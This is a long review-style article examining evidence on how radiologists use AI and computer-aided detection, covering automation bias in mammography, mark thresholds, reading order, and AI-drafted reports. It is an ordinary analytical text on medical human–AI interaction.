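Computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms, is much older than the AI in these studies. The FDA approved the first CAD product in 1998. *Interpretation time for screening mammography* (Schwartz, Hillis and colleagues, 2020) cites surveys from 2007 to 2016 in which about 90% of American mammography sites used CAD.

In Britain, 50 readers tested one of these programs on 180 cases, and it had no significant effect on their average sensitivity or specificity. In *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) studied what happened when the software was wrong. They assembled another 60 cases, including 30 cancers, and chose mostly cancers that the software had missed. The software had marked 11 of the cancers only in the wrong place and had left nine unmarked.

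Twenty readers from the trial judged these cases with the software's marks. They recalled so few of the women with cancer that the researchers asked 19 other readers to judge the same cases without the software. The table shows what share of the decisions on cancer cases were correct.

| Software result | Cancers | Readers with software | Readers without software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked correctly | 10 | 81% | 90% |
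| Marked only in the wrong place | 11 | 53% | 66% |
| Unmarked | 9 | 21% | 46% |

Six experienced readers later reviewed the cancers, and the researchers concluded from their answers that six of the cancers were probably invisible on the mammogram. Among the remaining unmarked cancers, readers recalled 33% with the software and 54% without it, so the difficulty of the cases does not explain the gap.

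Differences between the two groups may explain part of the 25-point gap on unmarked cancers, because the researchers could not assign readers at random. Twelve of the 20 readers with the software were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 without it. The readers with the software also did nine percentage points worse on cancers that it had marked correctly, where it should have helped them, although that difference was not significant. If it reflects a general reluctance to recall women, the software could still account for about 16 of the 25 points.

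This experiment has different weaknesses from the one by Taib and colleagues. Nobody read the cases twice, so a change between sessions can't explain the result. The two studies were done more than 20 years apart with different software, and in both, readers found far fewer unmarked cancers when they had the software. Together they are better evidence of automation bias than either is alone.

Alberdi and colleagues offer two explanations. Readers may stop searching early when they see no marks, or they may notice something doubtful but dismiss it as harmless because the software has not marked it. The small change in eye movements in the 2026 study fits the second explanation better. If that explanation is correct, telling readers to search the whole image will not be enough, because they may already have looked at the cancer.

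The readers also seem to have had trouble noticing how often the software failed. Only ten of the 20 returned a questionnaire after the experiment. Five of those ten found the marks more useful than in the earlier trial because fewer marks were distracting. But the software had missed two thirds of the cancers, about twice the share it missed in the earlier trial.

The trial's average result hid differences between readers. Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini (2013) reanalysed its data in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* and found that the software helped readers who were worse at telling cancer from healthy tissue and hindered those who were better at it.

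### How many marks to show

An AI that scores every suspicious area needs a threshold, the lowest score at which the viewer shows a mark. In the 2026 study, the viewer showed marks for scores of 10 or higher out of 100. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* used software from the same company but flagged an examination only if it scored 40 or higher, a threshold the researchers chose to match the specificity of an average radiologist. The lower threshold leaves fewer cancers unmarked but puts marks on more healthy women's mammograms.

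Early software produced so many false marks that readers learned to dismiss them. In one study, the program used in the British trial averaged 2.06 marks per case, according to Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues in *Computer Aided Detection*. With five or six cancers per 1,000 women, about 99% of those marks must be false, even if the software marks every cancer in both views. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* cites a study in which radiologists rejected 97.4% of the marks.

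Rejecting a mark takes time. Schwartz and colleagues analysed 1,832 mammograms that ten radiologists had read in routine work with this kind of software. Each additional mark was associated with a 4.35% longer reading time (95% confidence interval 2.80% to 5.92%), after adjustment for the number of images, breast density and the radiologist's conclusion. That is about one second per mark on a 25-second reading. Contrary to what the researchers had suspected, the result did not suggest that radiologists ignore the marks when there are many.

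In the 2026 study, the median reading time was 25 seconds for cases without marks and 34 seconds for those with four or more. This 36% increase is about twice what four marks would add at the rate Schwartz and colleagues found. But both studies compare different mammograms, and those with more marks probably also contain more features that a careful reader would examine anyway. Showing readers the same mammograms with different thresholds for marking would measure the delay the marks themselves cause.

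British researchers quoted by AuntMinnie advise AI companies to prioritize reducing missed cancers, because readers may dismiss false marks, but not to increase the number of marks. Companies can do both only by improving the algorithm, because lowering the threshold marks more cancers but also adds false marks, as with NaviPath's sensitivity slider.

Suppose that a programme screens 10,000 women, 60 of whom have cancer.

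**Invented figures, for illustration only**

| | Threshold 40 | Threshold 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer, marked | 48 | 54 |
| Women with cancer, unmarked | 12 | 6 |
| Healthy women with false marks | 900 | 3,000 |

If readers find 80% of the marked cancers and 40% of the unmarked ones, they find about 43 cancers with the higher threshold and 46 with the lower one. The lower threshold puts false marks on another 2,100 mammograms. If each of these takes five extra seconds to read, readers need about three more hours, which seems worthwhile to find two or three more cancers.

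But readers may respond differently to the marks when the threshold is lower. About 5% of the women with marks have cancer at the higher threshold, and fewer than 2% do at the lower one. If readers become slightly more dismissive of marks and find 75% of the marked cancers instead of 80%, they again find only about 43 cancers, and the benefit of the lower threshold is lost. They may also search unmarked mammograms less carefully, because the absence of a mark is a more reliable sign that a woman does not have cancer.

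Readers sometimes dismiss correct AI results. In many screening programmes, two people read each mammogram, and *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* tested AI as the first reader. The second reader was more likely to overturn a wrong reading from the AI than one from a human, but also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had correctly identified.

The best threshold also depends on which cancers the additional marks identify. Alberdi and colleagues point out that software prevents no errors if it is right only about cases that readers already judge correctly. A company that tests its thresholds on the algorithm alone can count the additional cancers marked, but it needs a reader study to find out how many of them readers would have missed without the marks.

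No threshold can guarantee that every cancer gets a mark. A comment quoted in AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* points out that the AI in the earlier eye-tracking study could have marked all the cancers if it had also marked half of the healthy women's mammograms. Radiologists could then have skipped the other half. But that test included only 75 cancers. An AI that finds all 75 could still miss up to 4% of cancers in general, and nobody would look for them on the skipped mammograms.

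The size of the marks may matter as well as their number. *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* analysed older software whose marks varied in size. Among 861 randomly chosen healthy women, readers were more likely to recall those with larger marks. Large marks may make harmless tissue look more suspicious, or they may surround structures that already look suspicious. An experiment that changed only the size of the marks could distinguish between these explanations.

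A viewer can also hide the marks until the reader asks about a particular spot. *Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support* describes a workstation where readers click on a suspicious place to see whether the AI has a finding there and, if so, its score. Nine readers tested it on 120 cases, including 40 with a cancer that the original screening had missed. This design saves readers from dismissing false marks one by one, but it can't alert them to a cancer in a place they don't click.

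## Whether the expert judges before or after seeing the AI result

When a mammography workstation shows an AI finding only after the reader clicks on a spot, the reader has to suspect that spot before learning what the AI found. In second reading, the expert judges the whole case before seeing the AI result, while concurrent reading shows the result from the start.

The main argument for second reading is that experts form their first answer without the AI's influence. Experts who see the AI's result first may stay too close to it, as pathologists did with the AI's tumour-cell percentages. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) cites an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people without specialist training relied less on wrong AI advice when they had to answer first.

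Readers who judge before seeing the AI result may instead defend their first answer. People tend to favour evidence that supports what they already believe (confirmation bias). Fogliato and colleagues also cite research in which people regretted decisions more when they had reversed them, even though reversing had improved the results. Second reading also seems bound to take longer, because the reader works through the case unaided and then has to reopen it.

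Both arguments assume that experts give more weight to whichever comes first, their own judgment or the AI result. If so, experts who judge first will follow fewer wrong AI results but also fewer correct ones. Their accuracy improves only if the mistakes they avoid outnumber the corrections they miss, which depends on how often the AI is right when it disagrees with the expert.

### Nineteen veterinary radiologists

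Fogliato and colleagues came closest to testing order alone. They divided radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company, into two groups with similar experience and gave both the same 40 X-rays of dogs. For each image, the radiologists decided which of 33 findings were present. A red triangle marked every finding that the AI rated at least 60% confident. Eleven radiologists saw the AI results together with the image, and eight saw them only after recording provisional answers.

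| | AI visible from the start | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that matched the AI | 91% | 89% |
| Flagged findings that the radiologist reported | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy, all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy on clear findings, AI correct | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy on clear findings, AI incorrect | 62% | 66% |
| Agreement between radiologists (kappa) | 0.55 | 0.49 |

Radiologists who judged first agreed with the AI slightly less often (p = 0.04, one-sided). On clear findings, where radiologists usually agree with each other, they did slightly worse when the AI was right and slightly better when it was wrong. Both arguments predict this pattern, but the standard errors are too large to confirm it. When the AI was wrong, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of judging first runs from about 5 points worse to 13 points better.

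The red triangles provide stronger evidence. Findings just below the 60% AI confidence threshold should be similar to those just above it, except for the triangle. Radiologists who saw the AI result from the start reported 20% of the findings just below the threshold and 48% of those just above it. For radiologists who judged first, the shares were 25% and 40%. The researchers' model, which uses all the findings, estimates a jump of 24 percentage points when the AI result was visible from the start and 11 points when radiologists judged first (p < 0.01). The triangle had little effect on findings that needed immediate care, perhaps because radiologists examined these more carefully.

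Experts who judged before seeing the AI result revised only 70 of 10,560 answers after seeing it. Even when their answer differed from the AI's, they changed it only about 5% of the time. They may have been defending their answers, or may not have wanted to go through 33 findings again.

### Prostate MRI: eight radiologists, two sessions

*Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested both orders on a harder task with eight practising radiologists from the United States, Turkey and Italy. Their single main decision was whether an MRI scan showed clinically significant prostate cancer.

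In the judge-first session, the experts diagnosed 75 patients alone, then saw the AI's answer and its outline of any suspected tumour, and gave a final diagnosis. In the AI-first session, at least 30 days later, they diagnosed 100 patients, with the AI result on screen from the start. Fifty patients appeared in both sessions. Biopsies had established which patients had cancer.

In the judge-first session, the radiologists were right in 63.2% of cases without AI and 66.2% with it, while the AI alone was right in 69.3%. In the AI-first session, the radiologists were right in 69.6% of cases, but the AI was right in 76.0%, so the new cases were probably easier. The table therefore covers only the 50 patients included in both sessions.

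| | Radiologist alone | With AI, own answer first | With AI from the start | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62.5% | 65.7% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Sensitivity | 81.2% | 85.9% | 87.5% | 93.8% |
| Specificity | 53.7% | 56.2% | 54.0% | 58.8% |
| AUC | 0.675 | 0.711 | 0.708 | 0.763 |
| Median time per case | 123 s | 145 s | 116 s | |

The two ways of using the AI did not differ significantly in accuracy or any other measure of diagnostic performance, and the radiologists did worse than the AI in both sessions.

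In the judge-first session, the radiologists' first answer differed from the AI's in 181 of 600 diagnoses, and they changed it in 37 of these (20.4%). Since there were only two possible answers, one side was always right. The AI was right in 109 of the disagreements, and the radiologists switched to its answer in 29 of those (27%). The radiologists were right in the other 72, and switched in 8 (11%). So they had some ability to tell good advice from bad, but they kept 80 wrong answers that the AI could have corrected.

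Chen and colleagues call this under-reliance. But the AI was right in only 60% of the disagreements, so a radiologist who always switched to its answer would have lost 64 more correct answers to gain those 80. Someone who does not know how often the AI is right has little reason to do this.

### Feedback on past performance

Before the AI-first session, Chen and colleagues showed each radiologist a feedback page with their accuracy, sensitivity and specificity in the judge-first session, both alone and with AI, alongside the AI's own results. It also showed how often the radiologist had disagreed with the AI, how often they had changed their answer, and how many of those changes were right. The radiologists had to answer a question about the figures before they could continue.

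Their final answers then matched the AI's in 78.4% of cases, compared with 75.5% in the judge-first session. The small increase could come from the feedback, from seeing the AI result immediately, or from the 50 new cases. The feedback does not seem to have improved the radiologists' opinion of the AI. They rated its accuracy 2.4 out of 5 on average after the judge-first session and 2.1 after the AI-first session, although it was more accurate than they were. They complained that it raised false alarms in harmless tissue and missed tumours, and these mistakes may have influenced their opinion more than the percentages in the feedback did.

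The sessions cannot show the effect of order alone, because the radiologists in the AI-first session had also received feedback, practised with the software and seen half the patients before. Feedback might have improved their use of the AI while seeing its result first made them less careful, so the two effects could have offset each other. To separate order from feedback, researchers could randomly assign radiologists to one of the two orders and give half of each group feedback. This would need many more than eight radiologists, since eight would leave only two for each combination.

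### Breast ultrasound: three radiologists

*Impact of Data Presentation on Physician Performance Utilizing Artificial Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (Barinov, Jairaj and colleagues, 2018) found a much larger difference between the two orders in breast ultrasound. Three radiologists rated each of 500 lumps and other lesions without the AI, then rated it again after seeing the AI's score. Four weeks later, they read 450 of the cases with the score visible from the start.

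| | Alone | Second reading | Concurrent reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, over 20 years' experience | 0.762 | 0.794 | 0.821 |
| AUC, over 10 years' experience | 0.754 | 0.767 | 0.831 |
| AUC, over 5 years' experience | 0.733 | 0.786 | 0.799 |
| Average agreement between two radiologists | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.70 |

The AI alone had an AUC of 0.865. All three radiologists improved significantly with concurrent reading, and none did with second reading. But the researchers compared each condition only with reading alone, so these results do not show that every radiologist did better with one order than the other.

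The last row gives Kendall's tau-b, which measures how similarly two people rank the cases, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relationship. With concurrent reading, two different radiologists agreed more closely (0.70) than one radiologist working without AI agreed with their own ratings from four weeks earlier (0.57). The concurrent readers all saw the same AI scores, so they would have agreed more even if those scores had been poor.

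Concurrent reading always came last, so practice may explain part of the improvement. The researchers included 50 cases without AI in the later session to check the radiologists' consistency. Comparing accuracy on these cases between the two sessions would also have shown roughly how much practice helped. Some of the researchers worked for Koios Medical, which makes the software. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* summarises a larger test of Koios software, in which AI raised the average AUC of 15 physicians by 0.04, compared with 0.07 for concurrent reading here.

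Barinov and colleagues think that order matters more for diagnosis than for detection. A radiologist can add a spot that only the AI noticed without admitting that an earlier judgement was wrong. But if the AI calls a lump malignant after the radiologist has called it benign, one of them must be wrong. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a guide from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, reports a result that fits this idea. In a detection task, looking for nodules on chest CT, radiologists were faster with concurrent reading and performed only very slightly worse.

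### When the AI receives the doctor's answer

With a language model, the order can also affect the AI's answer. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 physicians written cases and a customised version of GPT-4. Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85% on average. Those who answered first averaged 75% before seeing the analysis and 82% after. The 3-point difference in final scores was not significant (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), but for the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (p = 0.026).

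Physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the AI system together with the case. In a sample of 29 cases from each group, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when the physician had answered first, and in 3% when the AI had answered first. Everett and colleagues conclude that the model sometimes anchored on the physician's answer, although they had instructed it to disregard that answer. An interface could avoid the problem by saving the physician's answer and withholding it from the AI until it has finished its own analysis.

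### Whether judging first takes longer

The veterinary radiologists averaged about 190 seconds per image whether they saw the AI results from the start or only after making their own judgment. But some were several times faster than others, and the standard errors are large enough that the true difference could be 80 seconds or more in either direction. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that those who saw the AI results from the start may have spent more time considering them.

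In the prostate study, checking the AI result after an independent diagnosis added about 21 seconds to the median time. Radiologists were 29 seconds faster in the AI-first session, but by then they had more practice and had already seen the patients who appeared in both sessions. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians took 688 seconds per case when they answered first and 631 when the AI did, but the difference was not significant. When the researchers excluded six participants who had not followed the instructions, all of whom had answered first, the difference rose to 92 seconds and became significant. Excluding them afterward weakens the comparison, because slower or more careful physicians may have been more likely to follow instructions.

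Judging first may therefore add less time than expected, but it limits how much time an AI can save. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* (2026), six radiologists' median time per case fell from 6 seconds without AI to 3 seconds with it. If they had first judged each case alone, they would have spent the 6 seconds before seeing the AI result.

### What the first answer records

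In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) used an interface that recorded participants' judgements both before and after they saw the AI result. The participants were 51 high-school students without medical training, so the results are weak evidence about how experts behave, but the study shows that recording both judgements is useful to researchers.

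The students looked for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays, once with AI and once without, 28 days apart. About half the students started with the AI. In the AI session, they ticked the features they saw, chose a diagnosis and rated their confidence. They then saw the AI's diagnosis, its confidence and a heatmap, and gave a final diagnosis and a new confidence rating. The researchers had chosen the images from a public collection so that the AI was wrong on 15 of the 50, according to the collection's labels.

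The students' final answers were right 60.4% of the time without AI and 65.3% with it. In the AI session, their first answers, given before they saw the AI's result, were also right 60.4% of the time, so the feature checklist and practice between sessions are unlikely to explain the gain. Of the 2,550 answers, students changed 184 from wrong to right and 59 from right to wrong.

The students' first answers also lower the estimate of automation bias. In about 398 final answers (15.6%), a student agreed with a wrong AI result, and Baltay and colleagues count all of these as over-reliance. But only 59 answers changed from right to wrong, so in at least 339 of the 398, the student had made the same mistake before seeing the AI. The AI may still have made students more certain of a wrong answer. The two confidence ratings could show this, but the researchers did not analyse how they changed.

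Whether a change counts as an improvement depends on the reference diagnosis. A panel of one radiologist and two trainees regraded the 50 images and found 23 too uncertain to diagnose. On those 23 images, the AI led to 116 corrections and 26 new errors, measured against the original labels. On the 27 clear images, it led to 61 corrections and 40 new errors, measured against the panel's diagnoses. Most of the apparent benefit therefore came from images whose correct diagnosis was in doubt. The AI was trained on labels from the same collection, so the students may partly have learned to follow that collection's conventions. The panel's diagnoses are also uncertain, because its members often disagreed (kappa 0.38).

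### Which readers gain from AI

Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, analysed public data from 227 radiologists who had read chest X-rays with and without AI. Agarwal and colleagues had collected the data using three designs:

- 159 radiologists read 30 cases with AI and 30 different cases without it. No one saw a case twice, but some may have had easier cases in one condition.
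- 33 radiologists read the same 60 cases with and without AI, in separate sessions.
- 35 radiologists read 50 cases without AI and then reviewed them with it, so the effect of the AI cannot be separated from that of a second look.

The radiologists gave probabilities for many possible findings on each X-ray, and Martin analysed the 15 for which the AI had also made predictions. An answer counted as correct if it fell on the same side of 50% as the average of five experts. Accuracy rose from 90.09% without AI to 90.61% with it, or about one more correct answer in every 200.

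Radiologists who were less accurate alone tended to gain more, and so did those whose confidence matched their accuracy more closely. A radiologist who is 95% confident on average but right 90% of the time has a five-point gap between confidence and accuracy. Among equally accurate radiologists, a gap one standard deviation smaller was associated with an additional gain of 0.49 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.93). A plausible reason is that people who know when they are unsure also know when to take advice.

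This would matter most in second reading, where readers decide which of their answers to reconsider. The association was strongest among the 35 radiologists who saw the AI's output on a second look (0.81 points) and weak among the 33 who read in separate sessions (0.15). But the confidence intervals overlap, and Martin did not register the analysis in advance. In an earlier analysis of 140 of the radiologists, *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) found that performance without AI did not consistently predict who would benefit from it.

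The same experiment might allow a better test of whether order matters. The code for the earlier analysis left out radiologists who saw the X-ray and the AI result one after the other. That analysis included 107 of the 159 radiologists who read different cases with and without AI, so the other 52 may be the ones who saw the AI result later. The public data do not identify them. If the original researchers still have a record of who they were, they could compare the two orders with many more readers than the 19 at Mars.

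## Reports that the AI has already filled in

When AI drafts a radiology report, its answer is on screen from the start, as in concurrent reading, and is also already in the document that the radiologist will sign. Agreeing with the AI takes no action, but to disagree, the radiologist has to delete a sentence, type a new one or choose a different entry.

If a draft describes fluid around a lung that has none, the radiologist can look for the fluid and delete the sentence. If it leaves out a real nodule, the radiologist has no sentence to check and has to find the nodule on the scan, then notice that the report doesn't mention it. A draft can also contain a sentence such as "the lungs are clear", which looks like the result of a careful search. *For the record*, a review of AI-written notes of medical consultations, also warns that omissions may be especially hard to spot because the clinician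 has to recognise what is absent.

Omissions are common in reports by both AI and people. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* summarises a large study of chest radiographs in which reviewers recorded an omission in 18.5% of their ratings of AI reports and 17.8% of their ratings of radiologists' reports. AI can leave things out even when it only has to copy them. In *Autonomous Structuring of Radiology Reports Across Modalities at Archive Scale* (2026), an AI transferred written reports into templates. Among its 100 lowest-scoring results, the main error was incomplete copying in 63, wrong or misplaced information in 29 and invented content in four.

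### Free text, an empty form and a prefilled form

A prefilled form combines two changes, the form itself and the AI's entries. *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues, 2025) tested them separately at University Hospital Aachen. Eight readers reported the same 35 bedside chest radiographs from intensive care in three sessions, at least two weeks apart. In the first session, they typed reports in their own words, with keyboard shortcuts for common phrases. In the second, they used a form with drop-down lists for heart size, congestion, and three other kinds of finding in each lung. In the third, the AI had already filled in the form, and they could keep or change its entries.

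Four of the readers were novices (two medical students and two residents) who had reported 75 chest radiographs on average. The other four were residents who had reported about 4,500 each. The reference was the majority vote of six expert radiologists. The researchers measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalises confusing "mild" with "severe" more than confusing "mild" with "moderate".

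| | Free text | Empty form | Prefilled form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with experts (kappa), all readers | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Novices | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| More experienced readers | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Time per radiograph, all readers | 88 s | 37 s | 25 s |
| Novices | 114 s | 51 s | 31 s |
| More experienced readers | 62 s | 24 s | 19 s |

Switching from free text to the empty form saved 51 seconds per film, and the AI's entries saved another 12. In a study that compared only free text with the prefilled form, all 63 seconds would have seemed to come from the AI. For the more experienced readers, the AI's entries saved only five seconds over the empty form, which was not statistically significant. Agreement hardly changed with the empty form but rose significantly once the AI had filled it in.

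The form may save less time in other settings. These readers typed their free-text reports, but many radiologists dictate theirs. Khoobi and colleagues cite a small brain-scan study by Harris and colleagues in which radiologists dictated their free text and a template seemed to slow them down. The Aachen test form also lacked the clinical version's fields for other abnormalities, such as bone damage or pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall).

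All eight readers used the three methods in the same order, so practice could have contributed to both steps. Khoobi and colleagues argue against this because agreement did not improve between the first two sessions. But practice can make readers faster without making them more accurate, as it did for pathologists reading digital slides.

### Fewer false alarms, but few extra findings

Novices missed 37 findings with the empty form and 78 with free text, even though every field on the form started at "none" or "normal" and an overlooked field would have recorded a normal result. The list probably reminded them what to look for. Their false positives, which were findings the experts had not seen, also rose from 196 with free text to 291 with the form. The more experienced readers missed slightly more findings with the empty form, 70 instead of 59.

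Adding the AI's entries to the form mainly reduced false positives. Across all readers, these fell from 451 with the empty form to 311 with the prefilled one, while missed findings fell only from 107 to 89. Novices missed 37 findings with the empty form and 36 with the prefilled one, so the AI did little to help them find abnormalities beyond those the empty form had already prompted them to look for.

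The AI's entries would have reached a kappa of 0.81 if submitted unchanged, compared with the readers' 0.71, so the readers' edits made the forms worse on balance. The researchers had told the readers that the AI was a work in progress and could make mistakes, and six of the eight readers reported low trust in it. The AI had also been trained on the hospital's own reports, so some of its lead may come from matching where local radiologists draw the line between "mild" and "moderate".

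Khoobi and colleagues did not analyse correct and incorrect AI entries separately, so their results don't show how many of the 89 missed findings the AI had also missed, or how many it had entered correctly before a reader removed them.

### Where the readers looked

An eye tracker recorded how long readers looked at the film and at the report. The table gives the average seconds per radiograph.

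| | Free text | Empty form | Prefilled form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices, film | 28.4 | 16.5 | 8.8 |
| Novices, report | 13.6 | 5.8 | 3.1 |
| More experienced readers, film | 8.1 | 6.1 | 6.5 |
| More experienced readers, report | 9.2 | 3.9 | 4.2 |

Khoobi and colleagues conclude that the form directs attention towards the image. With either form, the share of time spent on the film was higher than with free text, rising from 68% to 74% for novices and from 47% to 61% for more experienced readers. However, novices spent much less total time looking at the film. When the AI had filled in the form, they looked at the film for about half as long as when the form was empty, though with only four novices this drop was not significant.

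The researchers interpret the shorter viewing times as a more efficient search. Novices may also have stopped looking once the AI's entries seemed plausible, which would be a problem when the AI had missed something. The eye-tracking studies of mammograms do not show which explanation is right either. In Aachen, novices did not miss more of the listed findings despite the shorter search.

But the form did not list everything that can appear on a chest radiograph. With both versions, readers paid less attention to the tops of the lungs and to structures outside the lungs and heart. The study could not detect anything they missed there, because neither the form nor the reference had an entry for it. A form that helps readers report the findings it lists can therefore also make them more likely to miss others.

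### Drafts with planted errors

In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 draft reports for 20 chest CT scans by inserting findings from the original reports into a standard template. In half of the drafts, GPT-4 also added one to three errors, such as false or missing findings, so that the researchers would know which mistakes needed correcting. One radiologist and two residents wrote reports on all the scans, starting about half from a draft and the rest from the standard template.

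The median reporting time was 435 seconds with a draft and 573 with the template, a significant reduction of 24%. An independent radiologist then checked the signed reports for clinically significant errors. The published averages correspond to 8 errors in the 30 reports that began as drafts and 11 in the 29 that began as templates. The difference was not significant, and the study was far too small to show that drafts are safe. Four of the study's seven authors worked part-time for a2z Radiology AI, a company one of them had co-founded.

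The interface highlighted every abnormal finding in a draft, correct or not. This drew attention to planted false findings, but where a real finding had been omitted, the draft had only a normal sentence with no highlight. Acosta and colleagues do not report how many planted errors of each kind remained in the signed reports, so it is unclear whether readers had more trouble with the omissions.

The standard template is also a kind of prefilled report, since it describes every organ as normal. Radiologists who use it already have to notice every abnormality without help from the text. But they know that nobody has examined the scan yet, whereas an AI draft that lists three findings may lead them to think there are no others.

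A suggested conclusion can strongly influence radiologists. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion after seeing a category that supposedly came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists chose the correct category for 82.3% of the mammograms when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. The review raises the concern that fluent text could be even more persuasive, but none of the studies it found had tested this directly.

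### Drafts in hospital use

*Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence from routine care on both speed and quality. A 12-hospital system at Northwestern University made AI drafts available in its normal reporting software. The study compared 11,980 radiographs that radiologists had reported from a draft with 11,980 that the same radiologists had reported before they first used one.

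The average time per report fell by 15.5%, from 189.2 seconds to 159.8. The margin of error on this 29.4-second difference was large, at plus or minus 21.5 seconds. Radiologists who did not use the AI showed no change over the same period, so a general speed-up in the department probably does not explain the drop. However, the study was not randomised, and radiologists could choose when to use a draft. If they ignored it on difficult films, the saving would look larger than it was.

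Other radiologists reviewed 800 of the reports, 400 from each group, without knowing which had begun as drafts. They found no significant difference in clinical accuracy or number of omissions, but a review of this size could have missed a small difference. If reviewers found omissions in 10% of the reports, for example, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the groups would extend about four percentage points in each direction.

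Radiologists later added corrections to 16 of the reports written without drafts and 17 of those written with them. These numbers are too small to rule out that using drafts halves or doubles the number of corrections. They also include only errors that someone noticed.

Huang and colleagues did not count how many of the drafts' errors remained after editing, but a separate part of their study shows that the drafts could miss a pneumothorax. Among 97,651 radiographs, 33 showed an unexpected pneumothorax that led the radiologist to notify the patient's clinical team. A program that searched the AI's drafts for these cases found 24 and missed nine. In the missed cases, the AI had typically written that there was no significant pneumothorax. The radiologist had called it small, suspected or uncertain in eight of the nine. Because the researchers used the radiologists' reports as the reference,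 these figures exclude any pneumothorax that both the AI and the radiologist missed.

In the preprint *From Bench to Bedside: A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* (2025), two junior radiologists independently reported each patient's scan, one with an AI draft and one without, so differences in case difficulty can't explain the results. Reports written with drafts received an average quality score of 4.36, compared with 4.12 for the others. The preprint also reports that radiologists using drafts were substantially faster on films with three or more findings. A senior radiologist corrected all the reports before the hospital used them, so the results apply to juniors whose work someone else checks.

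### Measured time and reported time

Some claims about time savings are based on users' estimates rather than timed work. In *NV-Reason-CT*, Myronenko, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe an NVIDIA AI that writes CT reports and explains its reasoning. Radiologists reported needing an average of 26.25 minutes per case without the AI and 13.13 minutes with it. The researchers describe these results as preliminary perceptions. The second figure is almost exactly half of the first, perhaps because some radiologists felt that the AI had halved their work.

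Readers' impressions can differ from their measured times. All three readers in the experiment by Acosta and colleagues said that drafts reduced their mental effort, but one reader's average time rose from 947 to 1,015 seconds. In Aachen, all eight readers rated the empty form as highly efficient, while only seven gave that rating to the prefilled form, which was faster.

Even an accurately measured time saving is weak evidence that drafts are safe, because a radiologist who signed every draft unread would save the most time. *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* reports that the median time to produce a chest radiograph report fell from 2 minutes to 32 seconds, and to 12 seconds for normal films. These figures don't show whether 12 seconds was enough to notice an omission. The times without AI are given in whole minutes, so the size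 of the saving is approximate. Dargan, writing for the Radiological Society of North America, describes a study in which placing AI findings directly in knee MRI reports shortened reporting time, especially for general radiologists, but this claim doesn't address the accuracy of the reports.

Better evidence comes from a laboratory study in which five radiologists read 758 chest radiographs with and without AI drafts. According to Health Imaging's *Generative AI increases efficiency, quality of radiology reports*, the drafts cut reading time from 34.2 seconds to 19.8 and improved report quality. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* adds that sensitivity rose for several findings and that one researcher worked for the AI's developer.

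In a later study, described in Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports*, five radiologists' reading time with such drafts fell from 25.8 seconds to 19.3 during the experiment. The share of drafts they accepted unchanged rose from 54.6% to 60.2%. The researchers attribute this to growing confidence, but warn that it did not necessarily affect the accuracy of the final reports. The radiologists may have learned to check more efficiently, or they may have checked less.

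### Different ways to edit

Experts can also correct a draft by telling the AI what to change. *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025) compared this with direct editing and with writing from scratch. Nine ophthalmologists answered 144 patient questions about cataract surgery. Giving the AI instructions took less effort than editing directly, but it was less precise and introduced errors. An instruction can change sentences that the expert has already checked, so the expert has to read the whole answer again.

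The AI can also suggest text while the radiologist writes. In *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting*, three radiologists reported 50 chest radiographs with and without such suggestions, which they could accept, change or reject. With suggestions, average writing time fell by 7.8% overall, which was not significant (p = 0.08), and by 18.3% for complex reports, which was significant. Report quality stayed about the same. The AI's text enters the report only when the radiologist accepts it, so the report doesn't start with statements of normal findings that nobody has checked. Testing whether this helps radiologists catch omissions would require comparing suggestions with complete drafts when both leave out the same findings.

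## AI results in routine radiology viewers: evidence from reading times

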